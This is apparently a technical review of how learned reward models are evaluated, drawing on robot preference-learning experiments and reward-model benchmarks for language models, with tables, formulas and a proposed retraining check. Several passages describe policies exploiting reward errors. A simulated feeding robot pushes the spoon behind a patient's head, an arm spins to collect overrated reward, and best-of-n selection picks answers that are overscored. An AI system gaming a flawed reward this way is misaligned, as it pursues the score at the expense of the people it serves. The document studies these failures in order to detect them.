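Suppose a test set contains 100 trajectories of a robot arm reaching for a target, with true returns that are the integers from 1 to 100. The learned reward orders all 4,950 pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. The arm can also fold up and spin, which no test trajectory shows. Spinning has a true return of −50, but the learned reward gives it 300, more than it gives any trajectory in the test set.

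If the policy that produced the test set spins once in 10,000 trajectories, a random set of 100 has a 1% chance of including a spin. Policy training goes through many more trajectories, and over 50,000 at the same frequency, the chance of at least one spin is 99.3%. After a spin earns 300, the training algorithm makes spinning more likely, and the final policy may do nothing else. Its true return is then −50, although a return of 100 was possible.

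A larger random test set would help little. Even a set of 10,000 trajectories would have a 37% chance of containing no spin, and a single spin would lower the accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

### When a low error limits regret

A short calculation shows what a low test error can guarantee. Let D(s,a) be the share of the test data that consists of action a in state s, and ε the average absolute error of the learned reward on those data. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy π spends on the same state and action, and J(π) its average true reward per step. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one, then

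$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\left[C(\pi^*)+C(\hat\pi)\right]\varepsilon,\qquad C(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}$$

Each policy's average reward under the learned reward differs from its true value by at most C(π)ε. Since $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ under the learned reward, its regret is at most the sum of the errors for these two policies.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. If neither policy takes any action more than twice as often as it appears in the data, the regret is at most 0.04. But if $\hat\pi$ always takes one action that makes up 0.5% of the data, C is 200 and the bound exceeds 2, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. Regret can reach 1 in this case, because overrating that action by 1 adds only 0.005 to the average error, which is within ε.

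For a fixed data distribution that covers every state and action, a sufficiently low error therefore guarantees low regret, but no single error threshold works for every data distribution. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of both results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, and show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

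### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed experiments on this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to get trajectories of mixed quality. They used the true return to label every pair in sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 preferences. The 1,770 test pairs came from 60 trajectories not used in training.

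They then trained new policies for a million steps on each learned reward. Two of the tasks, Feeding (bringing a spoonful of food to the patient's mouth) and Itch Scratching, simulate a robot caring for a patient. Each cell gives the reward's test accuracy and the true return of the resulting policy, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | 780 preferences | 7,140 preferences | 52,326 preferences | Policy trained on true reward |
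|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, −13 | 96.2%, −12 | 96.6%, −43 | −6 |
| Feeding | 89.1%, −153 | 96.0%, −45 | 97.6%, −27 | 129 |
| Itch Scratching | 86.9%, −57 | 91.8%, −68 | 92.8%, −47 | 248 |
| Lunar Lander | 92.1%, −5,496 | 93.7%, −6,272 | 94.3%, −747 | 179 |

In three of the four tasks, the most accurate reward also trained the best policy, so accuracy had some value for choosing among rewards. But it did not show whether the chosen reward was good enough. With the most data, policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded 10% of the time in the Reacher task and 1% in the scratching task, compared with 83% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward.

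A bad policy can also result from failed training, so Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to compute returns for both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward had a return of 45.0 and the other had 3.4, so training had worked and the learned reward was at fault. In HalfCheetah, the two-legged running task, the policy trained on a reward learned from 52,326 preferences had a return of 191, while the much better policy trained on the true reward had 816. The learned reward was therefore roughly right, and training had failed.

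In the Feeding task, the true reward falls as the distance between the spoon and the mouth grows. Almost all training trajectories approached from the front, where this distance equals the signed difference in position, and the network learned to give more reward for a lower signed difference. A spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth therefore scores −5, a spoon at the mouth scores 0, and a spoon 15 centimetres behind it scores +15. The robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

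Tien and colleagues also varied the inputs and labels to find out what makes such errors more likely:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** The Reacher network received the speed of the joints, which doesn't affect the true reward. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, and the policy learned to spin very fast. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically. It did not help in Feeding, where the error involved a relevant input.
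- **Wrong labels.** A simulated user who followed the Bradley-Terry formula gave about 3% wrong labels. Test accuracy was as high as with perfect labels or higher, but the policies were far worse. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% trained worse policies than rewards with less data and 98.5%.
- **Missing inputs.** When the reward network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded 4% of the time. With all the relevant inputs it succeeded 97% of the time.
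- **Complicated features.** Scratching depends on contact, movement and force together. The network failed to learn this combination until it received an extra input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched.

The results on inputs also matter for transfer preference accuracy (TPA). TPA can show that an embedding has lost the information about food if the test pairs include spills. It is much less likely to show that an embedding has kept irrelevant information about speed, because that information lowers accuracy on familiar trajectories little or not at all. Feature prediction error also misses irrelevant information, since it measures only whether the true features are present.

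Knowing the true reward does not remove the problem either. Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC distances to the true reward twice, on the trajectories used for reward learning and on those that the policies visited during their own training:

| Learned reward | Distance, reward-learning data | Distance, policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| some wrong labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
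| smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| all relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| missing inputs | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the reward-learning data, the distance ranks the reward trained on wrong labels and the reward from the larger network above their counterparts. Both rankings reverse on the data from policy training, which an evaluator has only after training a policy. The reward with missing inputs is the exception, because it is already far from the true reward on the reward-learning data.

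These experiments show that a learned reward function can have high accuracy and still produce a bad policy, and they help explain why. They do not show how often this happens, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit the problem. The experiments also used simulated preferences.

### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

In the experiments just described, the comparisons existed before any policy was trained on the reward. Christiano and colleagues instead alternated between collecting comparisons and training the policy. The policy acts, people compare clips of what it did, the reward network trains on the new answers, and the policy trains further. This corrects many errors automatically, because if the policy starts to exploit a flaw, the next clips show the resulting behaviour, people reject it, and the reward changes.

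The policy's final return is then a poor test of the final reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned in this way and trained new policies on them from random starting weights. They call the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner.

A HalfCheetah experiment varied how long the sampler trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps in total, with the number of comparisons fixed. Each setting had ten learned rewards, with five relearners trained on each. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so an evaluator judging by the samplers alone would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

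The likely reason is the mix of clips. With 1 million steps, the clips covered behaviour from bad to good. With 8 million, they mostly showed good running, so the reward network was trained on few examples of the transition from falling over to running. A new policy starts with the behaviour missing from those comparisons. This explanation is McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis, but longer sampler training did not significantly worsen relearning in their grid world.

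The grid world shows how much the design of the reward model can matter. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons hardly constrained the reward there. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so their returns did not reveal the difference between the relearners.

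Averaging helps because networks trained separately tend to make different errors where they have no data. Suppose staying inside earns 2 per step, and each of five networks gives 5 to a different spot in the outer room and 0 to the rest of it. An agent trained on one network goes to the spot that network overrates. Averaging the five rewards gives each spot 1, so an agent trained on the average stays inside. If all five networks overrate the same spot, averaging doesn't help.

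McKinney and colleagues used simulated preferences and simple tasks, and they warn that the remedies may differ at a larger scale. They also note that a reward that cannot train a second policy may be acceptable if the first policy is all anybody needs. But this failure matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot.

### Comparisons across several reward models

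To learn how well a score ranks rewards in general, and not just whether it fails in a single case, an evaluator has to score several rewards, train a policy on each, and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by policy performance. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient had a rank correlation of 0.65 with landing success, and the reward distances in the *STARC* experiment had correlations of up to 0.87 with regret, but the rewards in these tests were hand-tuned or random rather than learned.

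*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for learned robot rewards. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to watch a video of a simulated robot arm and grade its progress from 1 to 5. Their score is the mean absolute error on held-out videos. If the true grades of three videos are 5, 3 and 1 and the model predicts 4, 3 and 2, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. They then ran reinforcement learning to convergence on three tasks, using rewards from the original model and from versions saved at different stages of its training. The correlation between the model's accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.83.

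Accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance (the squared correlation). This is good evidence that a score computed on recorded data can be informative, but the conditions were favourable. The candidates ranged from a model with no training for the task to a fully trained one, a difference that any sensible score should detect. If a set of candidates had only a third of that spread in accuracy, with the same scatter in performance around the trend, the correlation would drop to about 0.44. Reinforcement learning also started from a policy already trained on demonstrations, which probably kept it closer to familiar behaviour than a random start would have.

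When Lee and colleagues trained the model to predict only success or failure instead of progress grades, policies learned much more slowly, even though the true success signal worked well. Comparing errors between different types of reward may therefore mislead an evaluator.

Choosing by accuracy is harder when all the candidates are reasonably good. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tuned settings once by the policy's return and once by the reward's average preference accuracy, for both the standard cross-entropy loss and its own adaptive loss. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot. Each cell gives the return, with the accuracy in brackets.

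| Task and loss | Chosen by return | Chosen by accuracy | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, standard | 2,724 (89.1%) | 2,621 (89.4%) | 4% |
| HalfCheetah, adaptive | 2,875 (89.5%) | 2,865 (90.8%) | 0.4% |
| Ant, standard | 2,918 (85.6%) | 2,751 (87.9%) | 6% |
| Ant, adaptive | 3,177 (85.5%) | 3,009 (89.2%) | 5% |
| Hopper, standard | 1,325 (92.1%) | 745 (93.2%) | 44% |
| Hopper, adaptive | 1,692 (91.4%) | 1,135 (93.3%) | 33% |

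In Hopper with the standard loss, the reward that was about one point more accurate came with a policy that earned little more than half as much as the other. In HalfCheetah and Ant, choosing by accuracy lowered the return by at most 6%, a loss many people would accept to avoid evaluating every policy.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to accuracy. Choosing by return can never give a lower return than choosing by accuracy from the same candidates, so some loss was almost certain. The settings also included those for training the policy, and a reward's accuracy gives little information about them. Each reward was tested on clips from the policy that trained alongside it, so the test pairs differed between candidates, and a policy that produces easily distinguished clips can give its reward a higher accuracy. Scoring all candidates on a common test set would have been a better test.

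The adaptive loss also illustrates something that accuracy ignores. It gives each pair its own scaling factor τ, small for ambiguous pairs and large for clear ones. If people prefer one clip with probability p, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward between the clips is

$$\Delta r=\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose τ can range from 0.1 to 5, and an ambiguous pair has p = 0.6 while a clear one has p = 0.95. If τ is at its lower limit for the ambiguous pair and its upper limit for the clear one, the reward differences are 0.04 and 14.7. Under the standard loss, where τ is always 1, they are 0.41 and 2.9. Both rewards order the pairs identically and have the same accuracy, but a policy that must trade one advantage for another may behave quite differently under them.

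*Event2Reward* is another case in which the size of the reward matters. Preference training made its comparison output 98.3% accurate on the four tasks used for reinforcement learning, but did not improve the policies, which learned from the separate progress output.

A more direct test scored the progress output itself on 46 recordings in which the robot made progress and then lost it, for example by dropping an object. The score was how often the predicted progress was lower after the loss than before. In the table, "relations" are labels stating which moments of a recording show more progress than others. The last column gives the policies' average success over the course of training.

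| Training of the progress output | Correct decreases | Average range of predictions | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| progress labels | 42% | 0.593 | 19.6% |
| progress labels and preferences | 49% | 0.568 | 19.4% |
| relations | 59% | 0.002 | 8.3% |
| progress labels and relations | 54% | 0.510 | 36.7% |

The version trained on relations alone had the best ordering score but produced the worst policies. Its predictions hardly varied, so they added almost nothing to the reward of 1 that the robot earned for finishing the task. Multiplying them by a few hundred might have helped, but the experiment used the same multiplier for every version. An evaluator who reported the range of the predictions alongside the ordering score would have noticed the problem without training a policy.

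This experiment measures how quickly a policy learns, and it cannot show the kind of failure that Tien and colleagues found. It used the predicted progress as a potential, set to zero at the end of each episode, and potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy. The results were also noisy. Policies trained on the task reward alone had an average success rate of 14.9%. Adding the nearly constant predictions should have made little difference, but the average with them was 8.3%. With five seeds per task, that gap could be due to chance.

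None of these studies measured TPA. Their results on ordinary accuracy probably apply to TPA too, since both metrics measure how many held-out pairs are ordered correctly. TPA may predict policy performance less reliably than ordinary accuracy does, because each preference network learns from few labels.

### Good policies from meaningless rewards

Policy performance can also be a misleading measure of reward quality, especially in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from recorded data without acting. The 2025 paper *Similarity as Reward Alignment* compares its reward-learning method, which has the same name, with an earlier reward model, the Preference Transformer. On a mixture of expert and mediocre Hopper data, the new method's rewards had a correlation of 0.55 with the true rewards, compared with −0.09 for the Preference Transformer, but the policy trained with the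 Preference Transformer performed better.

This looks like strong evidence against scoring rewards directly, but on such data the reward may hardly matter. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced every reward in 17 recorded datasets with a constant (the average reward) or with zero, then trained policies as usual. These are some of the returns, averaged over three seeds:

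| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 0% |
| Hopper, mediocre | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 0% |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 1% |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | 539% |
| medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 67% |

The loss is the drop in performance from a policy trained on the true reward to the best of three alternatives: a policy trained on a constant reward, one trained on zero reward, and one that acts at random. It was below 25% in 12 of the 17 datasets. On the Hopper mixture, training on a constant reward worked almost as well as training on the true one. A reward that correlates poorly with the true one could easily do well there too, so this result is weak evidence about whether the correlation predicts policy performance.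 The 2023 version of Shin and colleagues' paper, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, concludes that high performance on such data does not necessarily mean the learned reward is better.

One reason is that with a reward of zero everywhere, the algorithm behind these returns copies the recorded actions, and copying an expert works well. The reward matters when the data are random or come from many different tasks, as in the maze, where the recorded agent travels to random goals. The algorithm may also exaggerate the effect, because it made poor use of the data even with the true reward, doing worse on expert Hopper data than on mediocre data.

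Imitation does not fully explain these results. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found similar results with several other algorithms and dozens of datasets, even with the sign of every reward reversed. Some of the trained policies did much better than the policies that had produced the data.

Li and colleagues attribute the success of offline algorithms trained on wrong rewards to pessimism. These algorithms avoid actions with little data because their outcomes are uncertain. One of them subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that occurs $n$ times in the data. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the penalty is 0.1 for an action with 100 examples and 1 for an action with one example. When all rewards are zero, the agent minimises these penalties and stays where data are plentiful. Recordings often stop when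 a robot falls or touches something dangerous, so staying within the data also means staying upright and safe. Li and colleagues prove that, if the data have this kind of bias, sufficient pessimism leads to good policies under a class of wrong rewards. They caution that the bias can also favour behaviour the user doesn't want, in which case even training with the correct reward fails.

Pessimism also keeps a policy away from the unfamiliar behaviour that a learned reward may overrate. A reward that trains a good policy offline can therefore fail when an agent is free to explore.

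Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the true one. An evaluator can then express a learned reward's result as the share of the possible gain:

$$\text{share}=\frac{J_{\text{learned}}-J_{\text{trivial}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{trivial}}}$$

In the maze, the random policy gives the best trivial result, a return of 45, so a learned reward with a return of 120 achieves (120 − 45)/(135 − 45) = 83% of the gain. On the Hopper mixture, the denominator is 7, which is far too small for the percentage to be meaningful.

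### A small retraining check

Neither kind of test is sufficient alone, so an evaluator who has picked a reward model by its scores should also train a few policies with it before relying on it. The numbers in these steps are suggestions.

1. Train the reward model five times with different seeds and freeze each version. If the score was TPA, choose three of the test preferences, with the highest, the middle and the lowest accuracy, and do this for each.
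2. Train two new policies on each frozen reward, from random starting weights if the task allows it. The policy that helped to collect the comparisons doesn't count.
3. Train control policies on a constant reward and, if it is known, on the true reward. If the learned reward only adds shaping to a task reward, use the task reward alone as a control.
4. Record the learned return and the real outcome throughout training. Without a true reward, people can judge 20 rollouts from each of several stages. A learned return that rises while the outcomes get worse is a sign that the policy is exploiting an error.
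5. If a policy fails, calculate the learned return of a policy or demonstration known to be good. If it is lower than that of the failed policy, the reward is wrong. If it is higher, the training probably failed, and different settings may help.
6. Ask people to compare rollouts of the new policies with each other and with good demonstrations, then calculate the preference accuracy on these pairs.

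The last step tests the reward on behaviour that the original pairs could not contain. It also produces examples of failure, which *Position* (2026) argues that reward models for robots need. Three recent models agreed with people on only 72% to 77% of pairs in the paper's simplest tasks, such as picking up and placing an object.

Several reward seeds are worth more than many policies on a single reward. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between reward seeds and $\sigma_p$ the one between policies trained on the same reward, the standard error of the average over R rewards with S policies each is

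$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{RS}}$$

Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between learned rewards and also 10 points between policies trained on the same reward. Training ten policies on one reward then gives a mean success rate with a standard error of 10.5 points, while training two policies on each of five rewards reduces it to 5.5. Training one policy on each of ten rewards would reduce it further, to 4.5, but the evaluator could no longer tell whether a bad result came from the reward or from the training.

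The number of rollouts limits the conclusions too. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so a robot that could injure someone needs many more rollouts. In PointMass, a simple simulated task, Gleave and colleagues trained a policy in about 16 minutes, so the whole check, with ten policies and four controls, would take less than four hours.

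## Reward models for language models and what benchmark accuracy predicts

A reward model for a chatbot takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. The policy is the language model that writes the answers. Researchers mostly evaluate reward models by their preference accuracy on public benchmarks. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models with many reward models to find out what this accuracy predicts.

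### Prompts, preferred answers and rejected answers

Each test case consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer $y^+$ and K rejected answers. The reward model gets the case right only if the preferred answer has the highest reward:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i,y_i^{+})>\max_{k}r(x_i,y_{i,k}^{-})\right]$$

With K rejected answers per prompt, random guessing scores 1/(K + 1), which is 50% with one rejected answer and 25% with three, so scores from the two formats are not comparable. A reward model that orders 90% of single pairs correctly scores 73% with three rejected answers if its errors are independent. More generally, its score can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the errors fall on the same prompt.

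The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), covered chat, reasoning and safety, with one rejected answer per prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with three rejected answers per prompt. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it, partly because they had to pick the best of four answers instead of two. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' models than for the models Malik and colleagues trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

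RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so they don't overlap with the tests researchers use to evaluate finished chatbots. The last column shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average among the more than 100 models that Malik and colleagues evaluated.

| Domain | Cases | What the preferred answer does | Score |
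|---|---|---|---|
| factuality | 475 | avoids factual errors | 84.6% |
| precise instructions | 160 | obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| maths | 183 | reaches the correct result | 77.6% |
| safety | 450 | handles a risky request properly | 96.7% |
| focus | 495 | answers the question asked | 98.4% |
| ties | 102 | is one of several correct answers | 81.2% |
| average | | | 84.1% |

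The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer and give "red" and "green" similar scores. The average across domains gives each domain equal weight, so the small domains contribute most of its noise. The average has a standard error of about 1 point.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which a program can check for correctness. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs from either part. The best reward model in 2024, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes in the first part and scored the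 correct answer higher in 69% of pairs from the second. No model can match every vote, because each vote records one person's taste.

Many newer reward models are language models that read both answers, write out their reasons and name the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on pairs from RewardBench 2 and PPE, so chance was 50% on RewardBench 2 as well. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 93.4% on RewardBench 2 and 66.6% on PPE's votes, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 85.3% and 60.4%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0% on RewardBench 2 but only 62.7% on the votes, 7 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge may therefore score low on votes because its taste differs from the voters', rather than because it judges badly.

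Even studies that keep the four-answer format can use different cases. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain and sets aside another 500 cases for developing its method, so its averages are not directly comparable with the 84.1% above.

### Small reward networks on fixed embeddings

The usual reward model is itself a large language model, which makes it slow to train and test. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, propose computing an embedding of every answer once, freezing it and training only a small reward network on top. This is the same design that transfer preference accuracy (TPA) requires, applied to text. Their embeddings come from Gemma 2B, a language model with two billion weights, and contain 2,048 numbers per answer. The neural network on top has fewer than 0.6 million weights. These are the times for training on 10,000 samples and evaluating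 on 4,000:

| Reward model | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| decision trees (LightGBM) on embeddings | CPU | 8 seconds |
| small neural network on embeddings | CPU | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2 | GPU | 15 minutes |
| Gemma 2B, with a small share of trainable weights | GPU | 79 minutes |

The first two rows don't include the time for computing the embeddings. Sun and colleagues argue that embeddings require no extra computation because a language model already produces them while generating an answer. That holds only if the embeddings come from the same model that generates the answers. In their experiments, they also used Gemma 2B to compute embeddings for answers from two larger models.

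The quality test used prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with labels from a strong existing reward model, 5% to 45% of which were wrong. The small networks consistently did better than GPT-2. They matched the Gemma 2B reward model on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness, where Gemma 2B gained more from additional and cleaner labels. This is probably because training the whole model can make up for information missing from the embedding.

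The study gives less evidence about sensitivity to the network on top, because it compares decision trees with one neural network of 256 units and doesn't vary the width. Averaging the rewards of ten models helped both types but helped the trees more, so comparing single models can give different results from comparing averages. The benefit shrank when only 5% of the labels were wrong.

Training and testing 12,000 of these models took 22 hours on one 128-core machine without a GPU. At that speed, an evaluator can easily repeat a TPA measurement with several networks and many preferences. Sun and colleagues tested only two preferences, which is too few to show how well an embedding transfers in general.

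### Transfer to other languages and domains

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train the embedding itself to make a reward carry over. Their method, DIAL, needs labelled preferences in one domain, such as English, and unlabelled text in another, such as Korean. It adds two small networks to a language model. One, the critic, estimates how far apart the embeddings of the two domains are, and the other computes the reward. Training repeats three steps:

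1. Adjust the critic so that it measures the distance between the domains more accurately.
2. Adjust the language model so that the distance shrinks.
3. Adjust the language model and the reward network to predict the English preferences.

The test used answers from three Reddit forums, which a program had translated into three languages. These are average accuracies over the forums:

| Training data | Korean | Thai | Chinese | Average |
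|---|---|---|---|---|
| English labels | 60.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.0% |
| English labels and unlabelled target text (DIAL) | 66.3% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| labels in the target language | 66.0% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |

Wu and Choudhury report the improvement as 0.621 to 0.661; the first average here differs slightly because of rounding. DIAL did as well as training on labels in the target language, although it uses none. But the labels all came from the original English posts, so the test shows that the reward carries over to another language but doesn't show whether it fits the preferences of people in Korea or Thailand.

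The gains in other kinds of transfer varied. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3% for transfer from carefully written posts to ordinary internet text. It rose from 84.5% to 92.0% with only ten labelled examples of safe and unsafe answers. The rank correlation with human grades rose only from 0.508 to 0.556 for transfer from short arguments to full student essays, while a simpler method reached 0.562 and training on graded essays reached 0.855.

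DIAL can also match the wrong groups. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a source task where the odd one out is a vegetable among fruits, and a target task where it is a fruit among vegetables. If training matches fruits with fruits, the embeddings of the two domains coincide, but the reward picks the wrong item in the target task, and this mistake cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

DIAL's accuracy is not a TPA, because DIAL changes the embedding while it learns the preference.

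### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model generates n answers, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Only the order of these answers matters, and the language model would generate all of them anyway.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions, and each reward model picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Its score in the maths domain predicted the quality of its picks in maths and coding particularly well.

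Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a more controlled design. They trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different fraction of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible gain the learned reward achieved, where the possible gain is the improvement over the original language model from using the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share of the gain was 0.75 with best-of-n sampling.

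In a simple model, accuracy should strongly predict how well best-of-n sampling works. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, best-of-n sampling achieves a share $\sin(\pi(a-\tfrac12))$ of the gain it would achieve with the true reward, where $a$ is the accuracy on pairs of the language model's own answers. For any n, this share is 31% at an accuracy of 60%, 59% at 70%, 81% at 80% and 95% at 90%.

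Errors in real reward models are not independent noise. Wen and colleagues found that, as n grew, the true reward hardly fell for some combinations but clearly declined for others with similar accuracy. A larger n gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer that it scores far too highly.

### Training the language model on the reward

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which can then produce answers that no test set contains. Studies disagree widely on how well accuracy predicts the result, and they used different training algorithms. Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm that makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used RLOO, a related algorithm that needs less compute.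 Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers.

| Study | Reward models | Algorithm | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72 (calculated) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, each used on 4 language models | RLOO | below 0.4, sometimes negative |
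| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | −0.51 |

The choice of reward models explains much of the disagreement. Of the 17 in the experiment by Malik and colleagues, three were made deliberately bad by reversing their training labels. Excluding the worst of these three lowers the correlation from 0.72 to 0.21, and excluding all three lowers it to −0.72. A terrible reward model is easy to identify by its accuracy, but among the reasonable ones in this experiment, higher accuracy went with worse results.

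PPO training started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table groups the reward models by the language model and data used to train them. Best-of-16 and PPO scores are averages over different sets of tasks, so they can be compared down a column but not across a row.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine based on Tulu, similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
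| two based on Tulu, different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| three based on Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models based on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers, but PPO with them barely improved the language model. Among the nine in the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise applying a top reward model's training recipe to a model related to one's own language model, instead of downloading the top reward model. For each reward model, they reported the best saved version from several PPO settings, which may have hidden some cases where longer training did harm.

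This also helps explain why Wen and colleagues found a fairly high correlation with PPO. Their ten reward models and the policy all started from the same language model, so this kind of mismatch could not occur. The reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong, which is the kind of difference accuracy should detect.

Frick and colleagues' result has more in common with best-of-n sampling than with PPO. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired the answer the reward model chose as best with a random one of the others, and trained the language model on these pairs with DPO. The reward model therefore only ranked answers from the original language model, and the size of its rewards didn't matter.

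Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting language models. The best one would win about 55% of votes against the original, and four of the nine scored slightly below it. PPE's human-vote accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with the language models' scores. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 was also among the best results from many metrics and categories. The test labels and the final votes came from the same website, which probably also raised the correlation.

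For the same nine reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues had selected popular models that scored high on that benchmark, so the models may have differed too little in quality for it to distinguish them. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. A likely reason is that training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

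### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues identify a property that accuracy ignores completely: how much the rewards differ between the answers a policy is likely to give. They call it *reward variance*:

$$\text{Var}(x)=\sum_{y}\pi(y|x)\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\right)^2$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, each training step changes an answer's number in proportion to $\pi(y|x)(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))$. If all likely answers have nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

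Suppose a policy gives a good, a fair and a poor answer with equal probability, and its average true reward is 0. Reward model X ranks the answers correctly but gives them almost equal rewards. Reward model Y ranks the poor answer above the fair one.

| | True reward | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| good answer | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| fair answer | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |
| poor answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
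| accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.67 |
| average true reward after one step | | 0.002 | 0.127 |

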